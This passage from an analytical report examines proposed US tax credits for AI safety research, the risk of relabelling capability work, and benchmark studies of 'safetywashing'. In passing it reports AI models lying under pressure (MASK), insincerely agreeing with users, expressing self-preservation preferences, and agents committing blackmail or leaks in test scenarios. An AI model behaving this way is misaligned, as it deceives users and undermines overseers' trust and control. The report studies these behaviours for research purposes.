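| AI security | protections against "adversarial attacks and unauthorized access" | Guarding the company's trade secrets and customer accounts |
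| AI alignment | "ensuring AI systems align with human values" | RLHF that makes a chatbot more helpful |
| Transparency | "interpretability and explainability measures" | Tools that show engineers why a model gets sums wrong |
| AI governance | "oversight frameworks and risk management practices" | Controls that let corporate customers decide what their staff can do with a model |
| Data privacy | "privacy-preserving methodologies" | A way to train on customers' confidential records, which gives the model more data |
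| AI safety | "robustness and fail-safe mechanisms" | Training an office assistant to recover when one step of a task fails |
| Fairness | methods for ensuring "all users enjoy comparable benefits" | Better performance in less common languages |
| Human-AI collaboration | "effective human-AI interaction paradigms" | Redesigning a coding assistant so that programmers accept more of its suggestions |

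An inspector would have most trouble with the last area, because its wording does not mention harm and could cover most product design. In the security example, guarding a model against theft makes misuse less likely, but the company already has a strong commercial reason to do it. The problem there is more that the subsidy may pay for work the company would do anyway than that the work is relabelled. The privacy and robustness examples are dual-use.

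Small differences in a definition's wording could matter a good deal. In its memo, ARI describes fairness research as "identifying and mitigating discriminatory outcomes". Under that definition, a company that improved its model's Swahili would have to connect the work to discrimination, but under Haykel's it could claim the work almost automatically.

Companies also have their own reasons to do much of this research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argues for federal research on reliability partly on economic grounds. It cites a poll in which only 32 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI, and warns that low trust will slow adoption. Low trust also reduces developers' sales. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines how companies can use technical safety measures to reduce what the law costs them or to lobby for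 lighter penalties. A company could earn a credit for governance and privacy tools that serve either purpose.

Capability research can already earn the general research credit in the United States, since building a custom machine learning model often meets the test, according to Compute Law Blog. ARI says its credit should complement existing incentives, but does not specify whether a company could claim both for the same salary. If so, the company might claim $60,000 for an engineer paid $300,000 under the existing 20 per cent credit and another $75,000 under the new one. It would already have the technical records, so it would only need to describe the work again.

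The duty to publish would exclude some capability work. A company that discovers a much cheaper way to train models would probably rather keep it secret than reveal it to rivals for a quarter of the research cost. Haykel adds that publication would help outsiders judge whether the credit was supporting meaningful research. But companies could redact findings for security reasons, and Haykel lets the officials running the scheme decide what counts as an acceptable publication. A company might spend $50 million on a project and publish one paper about its safety results. OpenAI published its InstructGPT research without any credit, so the duty would not have excluded that project.

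The required safety policy would be less useful for telling projects apart. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such policies, which describe how each company manages risk as a whole.

### Two readings of the baseline rule

Under ARI's baseline rule, qualifying spending must exceed the previous year's. Haykel says this makes the credit reward new investment instead of subsidising what companies already do. That depends on how much of a company's spending earns the credit once the company has passed the baseline.

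Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, with $40 million of qualifying investments in 2024. He applies the 25 per cent rate to the whole $40 million rather than only the increase over 2023. On this reading, a small increase in reported spending can trigger a subsidy on the full amount. If Matrix had spent $39.9 million in 2023, reporting the same amount in 2024 would earn it nothing, but moving another $100,000 of salaries under a safety heading would earn it $10 million. If the rate applied only to the increase, the same $100,000 would earn $25,000.

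The example is also unclear about whether Matrix receives a $10 million tax credit or a tax exemption on $10 million of income. The credit would take $10 million off its tax bill. The exemption would save it $2.1 million at the 21 per cent federal corporate tax rate, or 5.25 per cent of the qualifying spending. Haykel calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income and offers the exemption as one possible way to apply the credit, while ARI's memo mentions only a credit. The table shows what Matrix would save under each reading if it had spent $36 million the year before.

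| | Credit against tax | Tax-exempt income |
|---|---|---|
| All $40m of qualifying spending counts | $10m | $2.1m |
| Only the $4m increase counts | $1m | $0.21m |

The most generous reading is worth almost 50 times as much as the least generous. The earlier model of relabelling assumes a linear credit without a baseline. In that model, cutting the rate from 25 to 5.25 per cent would reduce relabelling by about four-fifths and its cost by about 96 per cent. The lower rate would also give companies much less reason to do more safety research.

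Crediting only the increase in spending has a similar drawback, because each additional dollar raises the next year's baseline. If Matrix's spending is growing anyway and it spends one extra dollar this year, it gains 25 cents now and loses 25 cents next year. It profits only from having the 25 cents a year early, which is worth about 2 cents at 10 per cent interest. The credit therefore gives Matrix as little incentive to hire a safety researcher for a year as it does to relabel.

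If all spending counts, Matrix has to report slightly more every year to keep the whole credit. A company with a large pool of capability research could do this for ten years by relabelling a little more each year.

The baseline for the first year would come from a year before the definition existed. For 2023, Matrix might count only its alignment team, then for 2024 also include the engineers who do RLHF. Its reported safety spending would jump although nobody had changed jobs, and it could defend each figure on its own. A government could reduce the problem by making companies apply the same definition to both years, but it would still depend on their account of what the engineers were doing in 2023.

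### The case for paying anyway

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make the economic case for a credit. They write that AI laboratories invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The laboratories earn large rewards from powerful systems, while the rest of society bears the most serious risks. American policymakers resist ordinary regulation because they think it would handicap the country in a race with China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that a credit avoids this objection because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They also propose rewarding customers who buy secure AI products, and taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

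The size of the imbalance depends partly on how safety research is defined. If a company has a research budget of $10 billion and spends $100 million on work that everyone would call safety research, it spends 99 times as much on everything else. If it also counts $400 million of RLHF as safety research, the ratio falls to 19. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range includes both figures. A large imbalance strengthens the case for a subsidy, but it also leaves more capability work to relabel for every dollar of safety research.

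*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay for a wider audience, compares the credit to the one in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, he writes, and the orphan drug credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks the problem at AI companies is also how they allocate their resources, and cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of its computing power but, he says, gave it only 1 or 2 per cent.

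Arbel says the most serious objection to these subsidies is that safety work is hard to tell from capability work. He says the longer article includes attestation and audit mechanisms to deal with this. He also argues that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially if exposure would hurt their reputation.

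This argument is a good answer to the fear that companies would use the money to build more powerful systems, and the effective discount on capability research in the earlier worked example was only about an eighth of 1 per cent. The argument is a weaker answer to relabelling, because a company can relabel its research without diverting any money. If relabelling earns $25 million at little cost, a company would be irrational to refuse. Damage to its reputation is also less likely when it can defend every sentence of the claim and the public cannot see the tax return.

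In a 2025 draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recognised a weakness in the comparison with drugs. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, explains that drugs have clear regulatory endpoints while AI safety does not. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed starting with "broad but verifiable categories" of spending and refining them as the field matures, since waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. Their examples included alignment research, tests of resistance to attack, interpretability and staff training in secure design.

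An inspector can verify that a company spent $5 million on interpretability, but that does not show that the spending made anything safer. Narotzki reports that the two scholars acknowledged the difficulty of telling genuine efforts from superficial ones, and that tax authorities might need retraining or outside experts. The IRS had the same problem with refined coal, when its lawyers often had no engineer to consult. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also list measurement problems among the pitfalls of using taxes to address harms from AI.

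The draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* described current investment in safety as "paltry budgets and safety-washing initiatives" in its abstract. If that is right, part of what companies call safety research is already mislabelled, and a tax credit based on their own categories would pay for it from the first day.

Arbel gives a reasonable defence of starting with a broad definition. Nobody has yet found AI's equivalent of the three-point seat belt, he argues, so a narrow definition might exclude the research that discovers it. He also proposes awards and a public safety leaderboard, arguing that a company cannot consistently fake the achievements needed to top the leaderboard. But he notes in the same essay that safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company might top a leaderboard based on them without faking anything, simply by building a more capable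 model.

### No credit so far

Congress passed the 2025 budget package without ARI's credit. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the United States or Britain would reward companies for passing independent security audits of their AI models. In September 2025, it noted that no tax incentive of that kind had gone beyond a proposal.

Recent American bills take other approaches. FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* describes a 30 per cent credit, worth up to $2,500 a year for each employee, for training employees to use, manage and build AI systems. Courses on AI ethics and on writing prompts would both qualify. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) covers bills that would require audits and shutdown mechanisms, and a planned ban on superintelligent systems. *23 low-regret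 recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, does not propose a tax credit. Nobody can yet observe how companies would interpret a safety credit, so the best available test of a definition is to apply it to research that the field already disagrees about.

### Human feedback and step-by-step supervision

InstructGPT showed how RLHF can improve a product and reduce some harms at once. The dispute over whether RLHF was good for safety began with earlier research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defends his work from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge its actions by their expected consequences and train it to take actions they rate highly. He expects simple versions to run into difficulty and perhaps fail completely,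 because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well only until it could do harm.

Christiano writes that alignment research should address real alignment problems. He does not claim that all RLHF research is beneficial, and he rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. A company's tax adviser would be relying on that association to claim RLHF work as safety research.

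Christiano argued that RLHF made little difference to companies' profits because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour, worked nearly as well. A commenter on the post doubted this because ChatGPT had just succeeded and, in the commenter's view, differed from GPT-3 in almost nothing except RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an additional $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited most of this to RLHF. The figure is one person's guess, but a test of the model itself would not measure such effects on competition and investment.

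Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that, without the safety researchers, the team behind ChatGPT would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers did little harm by speeding up capabilities. But the same argument weakens the case for subsidising them, since a credit would have paid for a technique that companies were about to develop for their own reasons.

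Critics also question how much safety RLHF provides. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, cites evidence that larger models trained this way express harmful preferences for self-preservation and insincerely agree with their users. It quotes the argument that RLHF rewards whatever people find convincing, even when it is false. A company could therefore claim one credit for the original training and later another for research to correct its side effects.

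Step-by-step supervision is a safety method that directly improved performance. Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI (2023) compared two ways to judge a model's solutions to mathematical problems. Outcome supervision counts a solution as good if its final answer is right, so a model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would pass. In process supervision, people check each step and would mark the crossed-out sixes as an error. The researchers used about 800,000 labels for individual steps to train a second model, which picked the best of many solutions.

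The model trained with process supervision picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems in a test set, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final answers. Lightman and co-authors also argued that process supervision benefits safety, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. Researchers call the performance lost to a safety method an alignment tax, and here the tax was negative because the method improved performance.

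A sceptic can reply that the experiment measured mathematics, not safety, and that the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. An adviser could still easily write a claim, because the researchers themselves described a benefit for alignment. The adviser could reuse that description for later projects meant only to raise mathematics scores.

### Interpretability and automated safety researchers

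Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Their main safety aim is to find dangerous behaviour that a model hides from its users. An earlier section gave this work as an example of research with a large safety benefit and little effect on capability. But interpretability can also show engineers why a model fails at arithmetic, which can help them improve it.

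Supporters can fairly say that the gain in capability is indirect and may never arrive. Critics worry about tools that mainly help developers build better models faster, and *Catalytic Regulation* offers some indirect support for that concern. Arbel argues that a laboratory cannot stop competitors from adopting an interpretability breakthrough it publishes, and that companies have reason to withhold safety techniques that give them a market advantage. This argument assumes that interpretability research has commercial value.

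When a company pays for interpretability research, it may not know how it will use the resulting tool. Suppose it spends $10 million on a tool in 2027, uses it to look for deception in 2028, and uses it mostly to correct coding errors from 2029. Its 2027 claim for the credit was honest, and the later use does not make it false. To take back part of the credit, a government would need a rule for doing so and years of records about how engineers used the tool.

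The newest case is AI systems that carry out safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), published in August by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents that propose training methods and data to correct faults such as deception and excessive agreement with users. Across ten kinds of fault, the best methods significantly reduced the behaviour while largely preserving the model's general capability. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods that 28 experienced people devised for the same benchmarks. Each person had one attempt of at most eight hours, so the comparison does not show what they could have done with several weeks.

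These results suggest that the retrained models became safer without becoming much more capable, which is what a strict funder would want. But the project also involved agents that could devise ways to train AI models, and similar agents might devise ways to make models more capable in general. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a separate Anthropic experiment on a safety problem, in which the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent. The institute presents the result as evidence that AI companies are automating AI research in general.

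Critics also doubt that such research will make future systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment work consists of loosely defined tasks that are hard for people to supervise. Automated researchers might produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. The August study largely avoids this problem because it covers faults that public benchmarks can already measure, so its success provides little evidence about the harder tasks.

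The label could eventually affect which projects keep their staff and computing power, as well as who receives a tax credit. The Institute for Progress suggests that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move people and computing power from the riskiest projects to other work, such as research that makes further automation safer. Building automated safety researchers could count as either a risky project or safety research, and a company asked to give up a risky project would have a strong reason to call it safety research.

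### Intent, method and effect

A funder can define safety research by the researchers' intent, their methods, or the work's effect. The table applies each definition to the four cases.

| | Intent | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Safety in Christiano's account; mixed in a commercial product | Qualifies if the list includes alignment training | Less toxic text and a more useful product; wider effects disputed |
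| Step-by-step supervision | Safer and better reasoning | Qualifies if the list includes supervision of reasoning | Better mathematics; safety benefit not measured |
| Interpretability | Varies by team | Qualifies | Often unknown when the company files its claim |
| Automated safety researchers | Safety | Qualifies as alignment research | Fewer measured faults; research agents with wider uses |

A test of intent distinguishes Christiano's early research from a later project that uses the same technique to sell more subscriptions. This matters to funders who want to support people who will notice when a method stops helping and change direction. A grant panel can partly judge intent from applicants' earlier work, but a tax inspector usually has little besides the company's own description.

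Method is much easier to check, since payroll and computing records can show that a team did RLHF or interpretability research. ARI's eight areas are mostly a list of topics and methods, with a few words about purpose. Such a list treats every RLHF project alike. It also becomes outdated, because a method that begins as safety research can become a normal part of product development. The government then keeps paying for work that every company would now do anyway.

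Testing research by its effect on safety comes closest to what the public wants, but it can exclude valuable research. An interpretability team may take years to show that its work has made a system safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test compares the change in safety with the change in general capability, so the team would have no safety gain to report until then. The step-by-step study would also fail because it didn't measure safety, while a narrow fix for one benchmark might pass.

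The result of an effect test also depends on which effects the funder counts. Suppose a company spends $30 million building research agents and $10 million using them to correct faults in a model. If the inspector looks only at the corrected model, all $40 million appears to have gone to safety, but if the inspector also counts the agents' later work, most of the money may have gone to faster capability research. The company might not know what that work will be when it files the claim.

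## What benchmark studies show about safetywashing

A funder that judges safety research by its effect needs a way to measure safety. Machine learning researchers usually rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If a company can raise its score on a safety benchmark by training a larger model, a higher score is no evidence that it has done safety research. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, carried out the first large study of how many safety benchmarks have this weakness.

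### How the study measured the overlap

The researchers tested 26 chat models, which are language models trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. All were open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The researchers first scored each model on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They then rescaled the scores to give every benchmark the same average and spread, because benchmarks with widely spread scores would otherwise count for more.

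They then combined the 12 results into one capability score with a method called principal component analysis, which gives each benchmark a weight and adds up the weighted results:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The method keeps the overall size of the weights fixed and chooses the set that spreads the models' totals as widely as possible. The total is called the first principal component, and benchmarks whose results tend to correlate with the others get more weight in it. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance, which measures how far the models' results lie from the average. A model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest, so a single number captured most of the differences between models.

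Finally, the researchers ran the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated a capabilities correlation, the Spearman rank correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100 per cent if the two orders match, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping two neighbours in one order lowers it from 100 to 80 per cent.

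As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cited the 81.5 per cent correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that examine much the same thing. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. As a check, they also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where they could estimate it, and most results were similar.

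### Which benchmarks tracked capability

The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
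| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests despite wording meant to defeat the refusal | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for chemical, biological or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

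GPQA, a hard science exam, can be counted as a safety benchmark because its creators hoped it would help researchers study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers have also used QuALITY in scalable oversight experiments. But in the version of the study published in the conference proceedings, Ren and colleagues used GPQA as one of 14 capability benchmarks, so its high correlation with capabilities is unsurprising. The correlation still supports their complaint that researchers can call almost any difficult exam a safety test if they use it in a safety experiment.

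Benchmarks on the same topic often gave opposite results. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the passage does not contain the answer, and a model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3 per cent with capability. In the other kind, the passage gives the answer, so the model mostly needs to read carefully, and the correlation was 76.8 per cent. Results were also split for tests of whether a model withstands hostile inputs. AdvGLUE, an older test, adds typing errors and misleading rewording to ordinary language exercises. Its correlation was 65.5 per cent, about the same as the 61.7 per cent for the original exercises, so the changes did little to make it a separate test of safety. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, did not improve with capability.

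Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure whether a benchmark tracks capability, because they cannot tell from its subject. For most areas, they list plausible arguments for and against treating the work as safety research, and argue that these arguments poorly predict how benchmarks correlate with capability. This complicates defining qualifying research by topic, as the proposed American credit does with its eight headings, because a single heading such as fairness or robustness can include some benchmarks that track capability and others that don't.

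WMDP tests models on hazardous science relevant to weapons and gives them better safety scores for wrong answers. Its safety score therefore falls as capability rises, and the correlation is about as strong as QuALITY's. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unsuitable for safetywashing because a developer cannot improve its score by building a more capable model. But a developer with a weak model could earn a good score without any safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly observes that OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

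### Calibration, scored in two ways

A benchmark's scoring formula can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it is 70 per cent confident, it is right 70 per cent of the time. This is useful for safety because a person can then tell when to check the model's work.

Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error takes the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For both measures, lower is better. In the simplest case, where the model gives one confidence for each answer, the Brier score splits into two parts:

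Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

In this formula, c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. The first term is the squared RMS calibration error. The second term, called refinement, approaches zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, whether or not its confidence is accurate.

Suppose one model is 60 per cent confident in every answer and gets 60 per cent right, while another is 99 per cent confident and gets 90 per cent right.

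| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60% | 99% |
| Right answers | 60% | 90% |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.09 |
| Refinement | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.098 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. A company that replaced the first model with the second could truthfully report that its Brier score had fallen by more than half, and call this progress on calibration.

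The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across the chat models, compared with 20.1 per cent for the RMS calibration error (both reversed so that higher is better). For image classifiers the figures were 98.5 and 15.2 per cent. The RMS error's correlation varied by benchmark, however. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it was 47.9 per cent, above the researchers' own threshold for a low correlation, although the Brier score's was 99.2 per cent.

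The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may hardly change. But Ren and colleagues prefer a measure that excludes accuracy by design, because they do not expect people to limit the Brier score to that use. They note that early image recognition researchers used robustness measures that adjusted for general ability, but later researchers moved away from them.

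### Three routes to safetywashing

Ren and colleagues suggest three ways in which capability work can pass as safety work. In the first, "safety by association", people treat research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They write that some of this research is only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capability paper. If they are right, a tax inspector who judged a company's claim by the size of its safety team would miss any capability research done by that team.

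The second route is public relations. A company under public or regulatory pressure can report its results on safety benchmarks that correlate with capability, and each larger model will appear safer. The third is the incentive for grant applicants mentioned earlier, which is the closest of the three to relabelling under a subsidy.

These three explanations are plausible, but Ren and colleagues did not measure how often each one applies. They give one example of the public relations route, criticising Google DeepMind for reporting BBQ's easier questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models, even though BBQ's creators had included those questions only for comparison. The paper's correlations show how easily a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, but not how often developers do so.

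### Objections and replies

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) discussed their study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where two commenters questioned the method. One, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so a safety score could rise with capability because safety research had worked. The commenter added that if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlations for weapons tests could turn positive. Someone could also artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

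The study's own data support this objection. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 per cent for base models, which have had no training in conversation, and −31.4 per cent for chat models. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −19.6 per cent for base models and 40.4 per cent for chat models. In the proceedings version, Ren and colleagues credit RLHF with making toxicity fall as models grow, which earlier kinds of training had struggled to do. A high correlation can therefore result from successful safety research, and a funder that saw only the number might mistake it for a sign of safetywashing.

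Replying to shash42, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the models and benchmarks chosen. He called them a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The researchers hope that future training methods will tie more safety properties to capability, so that better models are also safer. They recommend remeasuring the correlations whenever training methods change.

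The other commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that a correlation doesn't show how much scores improve. If scores rise in order from 70 for the weakest model to 71 for the strongest, the correlation is 100 per cent, but no company would advertise a one-point gain. The commenter suggested also reporting how much scores vary between models. adamk largely agreed, and said the researchers had concentrated on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks.

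The small number of models is a further weakness. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 39 per cent, positive or negative, one time in twenty. These models were related, since eight came from a single Qwen series, so the real margin is probably wider. The strong correlations are well outside this margin, but the true correlation for jailbreaks, measured at −31.4 per cent, could easily be zero. The proceedings version, which used a different set of models and capability benchmarks, has a correlation of 29 per cent for BBQ's ambiguous questions instead of −37.3 per cent. Both versions describe the bias results as weak, which is safer than relying on either figure.

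Even a reliable correlation between a benchmark and capability describes a pattern across many models and does not directly measure the effect of a particular method. Suppose a team raises one model's TruthfulQA score by ten points without changing its capability score. That gain did not come from capability, even though the benchmark tracks capability across models. To decide whether the team had done safety research, a reviewer would need to compare the model before and after the change, as in Hendrycks and Mazeika's test.

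The researchers also advise their colleagues to leave aside safety properties that improve as models grow. This advice follows from the earlier point about faults that larger models will not have, but it assumes that the property will improve enough and soon enough. A rank correlation does not show how safe even the best model is, and people may be harmed while they wait for a better one. The trend also may not last. According to a footnote in the forum post, TruthfulQA appeared to track scale less closely in weaker models, and sycophancy may change in the same way.

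Ren and colleagues report that "around half" of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The share of safety research or funding that goes to capability work may not be half, because some benchmarks guide many projects and others very few. The study left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers planted in models because they had no well-established benchmarks. It also left out tests that researchers use only to check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, since nobody tries to improve a model's score on those.

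Besides measuring benchmarks, the study argues for limiting the term "safety research" to goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". It also calls alignment theory, the use of abstract argument to choose research problems, counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. The proposed definition would exclude much work on human preferences and scalable oversight, which other safety researchers consider essential. The correlations cannot settle that dispute, because they measure which scores rise with capability, not which research prevents accidents. The researchers seem to have applied their test evenly, though. Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, helped create both ETHICS, which had one of the highest correlations, and MACHIAVELLI, which had a low one.

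### Separating honesty from knowledge

Dropping a safety topic because its best-known benchmark tracks capability could be a mistake if the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing. On TruthfulQA, a model gets credit for knowing the truth, but it can know the truth and still say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this problem separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. Several of them had also worked on the earlier study.

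They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press statement. They then ask it neutral questions, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, to find out what it treats as true. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, whether or not those answers are correct. The leading models of the time lied in between 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2) of cases.

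Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. A company could not have used this honesty score to present a larger model as a safer one. However, larger models may look less honest partly because they know more, since the test does not count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief about the question. If a small model has consistent beliefs on half the questions and a large one on 90 per cent, and each lies on half of those, the small model lies on 25 per cent of all questions and the large one on 45 per cent.

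### Tests of AI agents

Newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that the link between safety scores and capability depended on the scoring formula, as it had for calibration. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 76 per cent with MMLU, but the share of safe records correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 16 per cent.

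A model could also raise its headline score simply by labelling more records unsafe. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 per cent of its labels are right because 52.7 per cent of the test records are unsafe. Its F1 score is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. A funder that paid for improvements in this score could therefore end up paying for a model that was no better at telling unsafe records from safe ones.

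Wang and colleagues also show that correlations across a small set of models can be misleading. In their first nine models, the correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records correctly identified was 85 per cent, but it fell to 16 per cent with 20 models. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, had a correlation of −64 per cent across seven models, but this apparent trade-off vanished with 18. Ren and colleagues tested a few more models than this, and their strongest results also held for base models, so those results are unlikely to vanish in a larger sample, though their weaker ones might.

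More capable agents sometimes score worse on safety benchmarks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with higher scores on knowledge exams did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44 per cent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions several other benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If this pattern holds, it would be harder to pass off a larger model as progress on this kind of safety. There would also be more scope for a subsidy to produce real safety research, because ordinary development would not solve the problem.

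### Benchmarks that disagree about safety

A company could also choose whichever safety benchmark suits its model, which would be easier if the benchmarks disagreed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), the largest later study, suggests that they often do. Desai, Truong and colleagues collected results for 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks, and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable results. They grouped the rest by what each is supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

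Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly correlated with each other, but many safety benchmarks did not. Correlations among bias tests, and among refusal tests, were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks in their own group, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Desai and colleagues found similar results for models released before and after October 2024, which is the best evidence so far that the overlap was not limited to the older models Ren and colleagues tested.

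Disagreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that are not necessarily correlated. Combining them into one score can hide the result for each part. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from nine safety tests with a newly generated test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and found a correlation of about −4 per cent. The refusal tests within the combined score correlated positively with the new test, but the content moderation tests correlated negatively. Models that refused most harmful requests scored low on the moderation tests because they produced little text for those tests to flag.

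The form of a test also affects its results. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by another language model tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. Sharing this scoring method predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing a subject did. Test format may explain some of the earlier findings, since most of the capability benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study, and several of the safety benchmarks that correlated with them, were multiple-choice tests. It cannot explain all of them, because MT-Bench uses a language model to judge open answers and still had a correlation of 78.7 per cent.

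BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. On average, its correlations with reasoning benchmarks were 15 percentage points stronger than its correlations with bias benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval, 7 to 23 points). Desai and colleagues add that this score is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had warned about part of the same benchmark two years earlier. Companies may sincerely believe that BBQ measures bias, and the test is well known and easy to run. But readers could still mistake better reasoning for less bias.

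## How large the distortion in AI safety funding has been

Nobody appears to have measured relabelling in AI safety funding, and none of the large funders seems to have published a review of how much capability work it has paid for. The closest recent research is *Frontier Lag* (2026), which describes an audit modelled on Ren and colleagues' benchmark study. The audit covers academic papers that test AI models in applied fields, and examines whether readers can learn what AI can do now from results for older models such as GPT-3.5. It does not cover who paid for the research or why.

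Anyone estimating the size of the distortion therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as who receives the money, what they publish and what companies have promised.

### How much money carries the label

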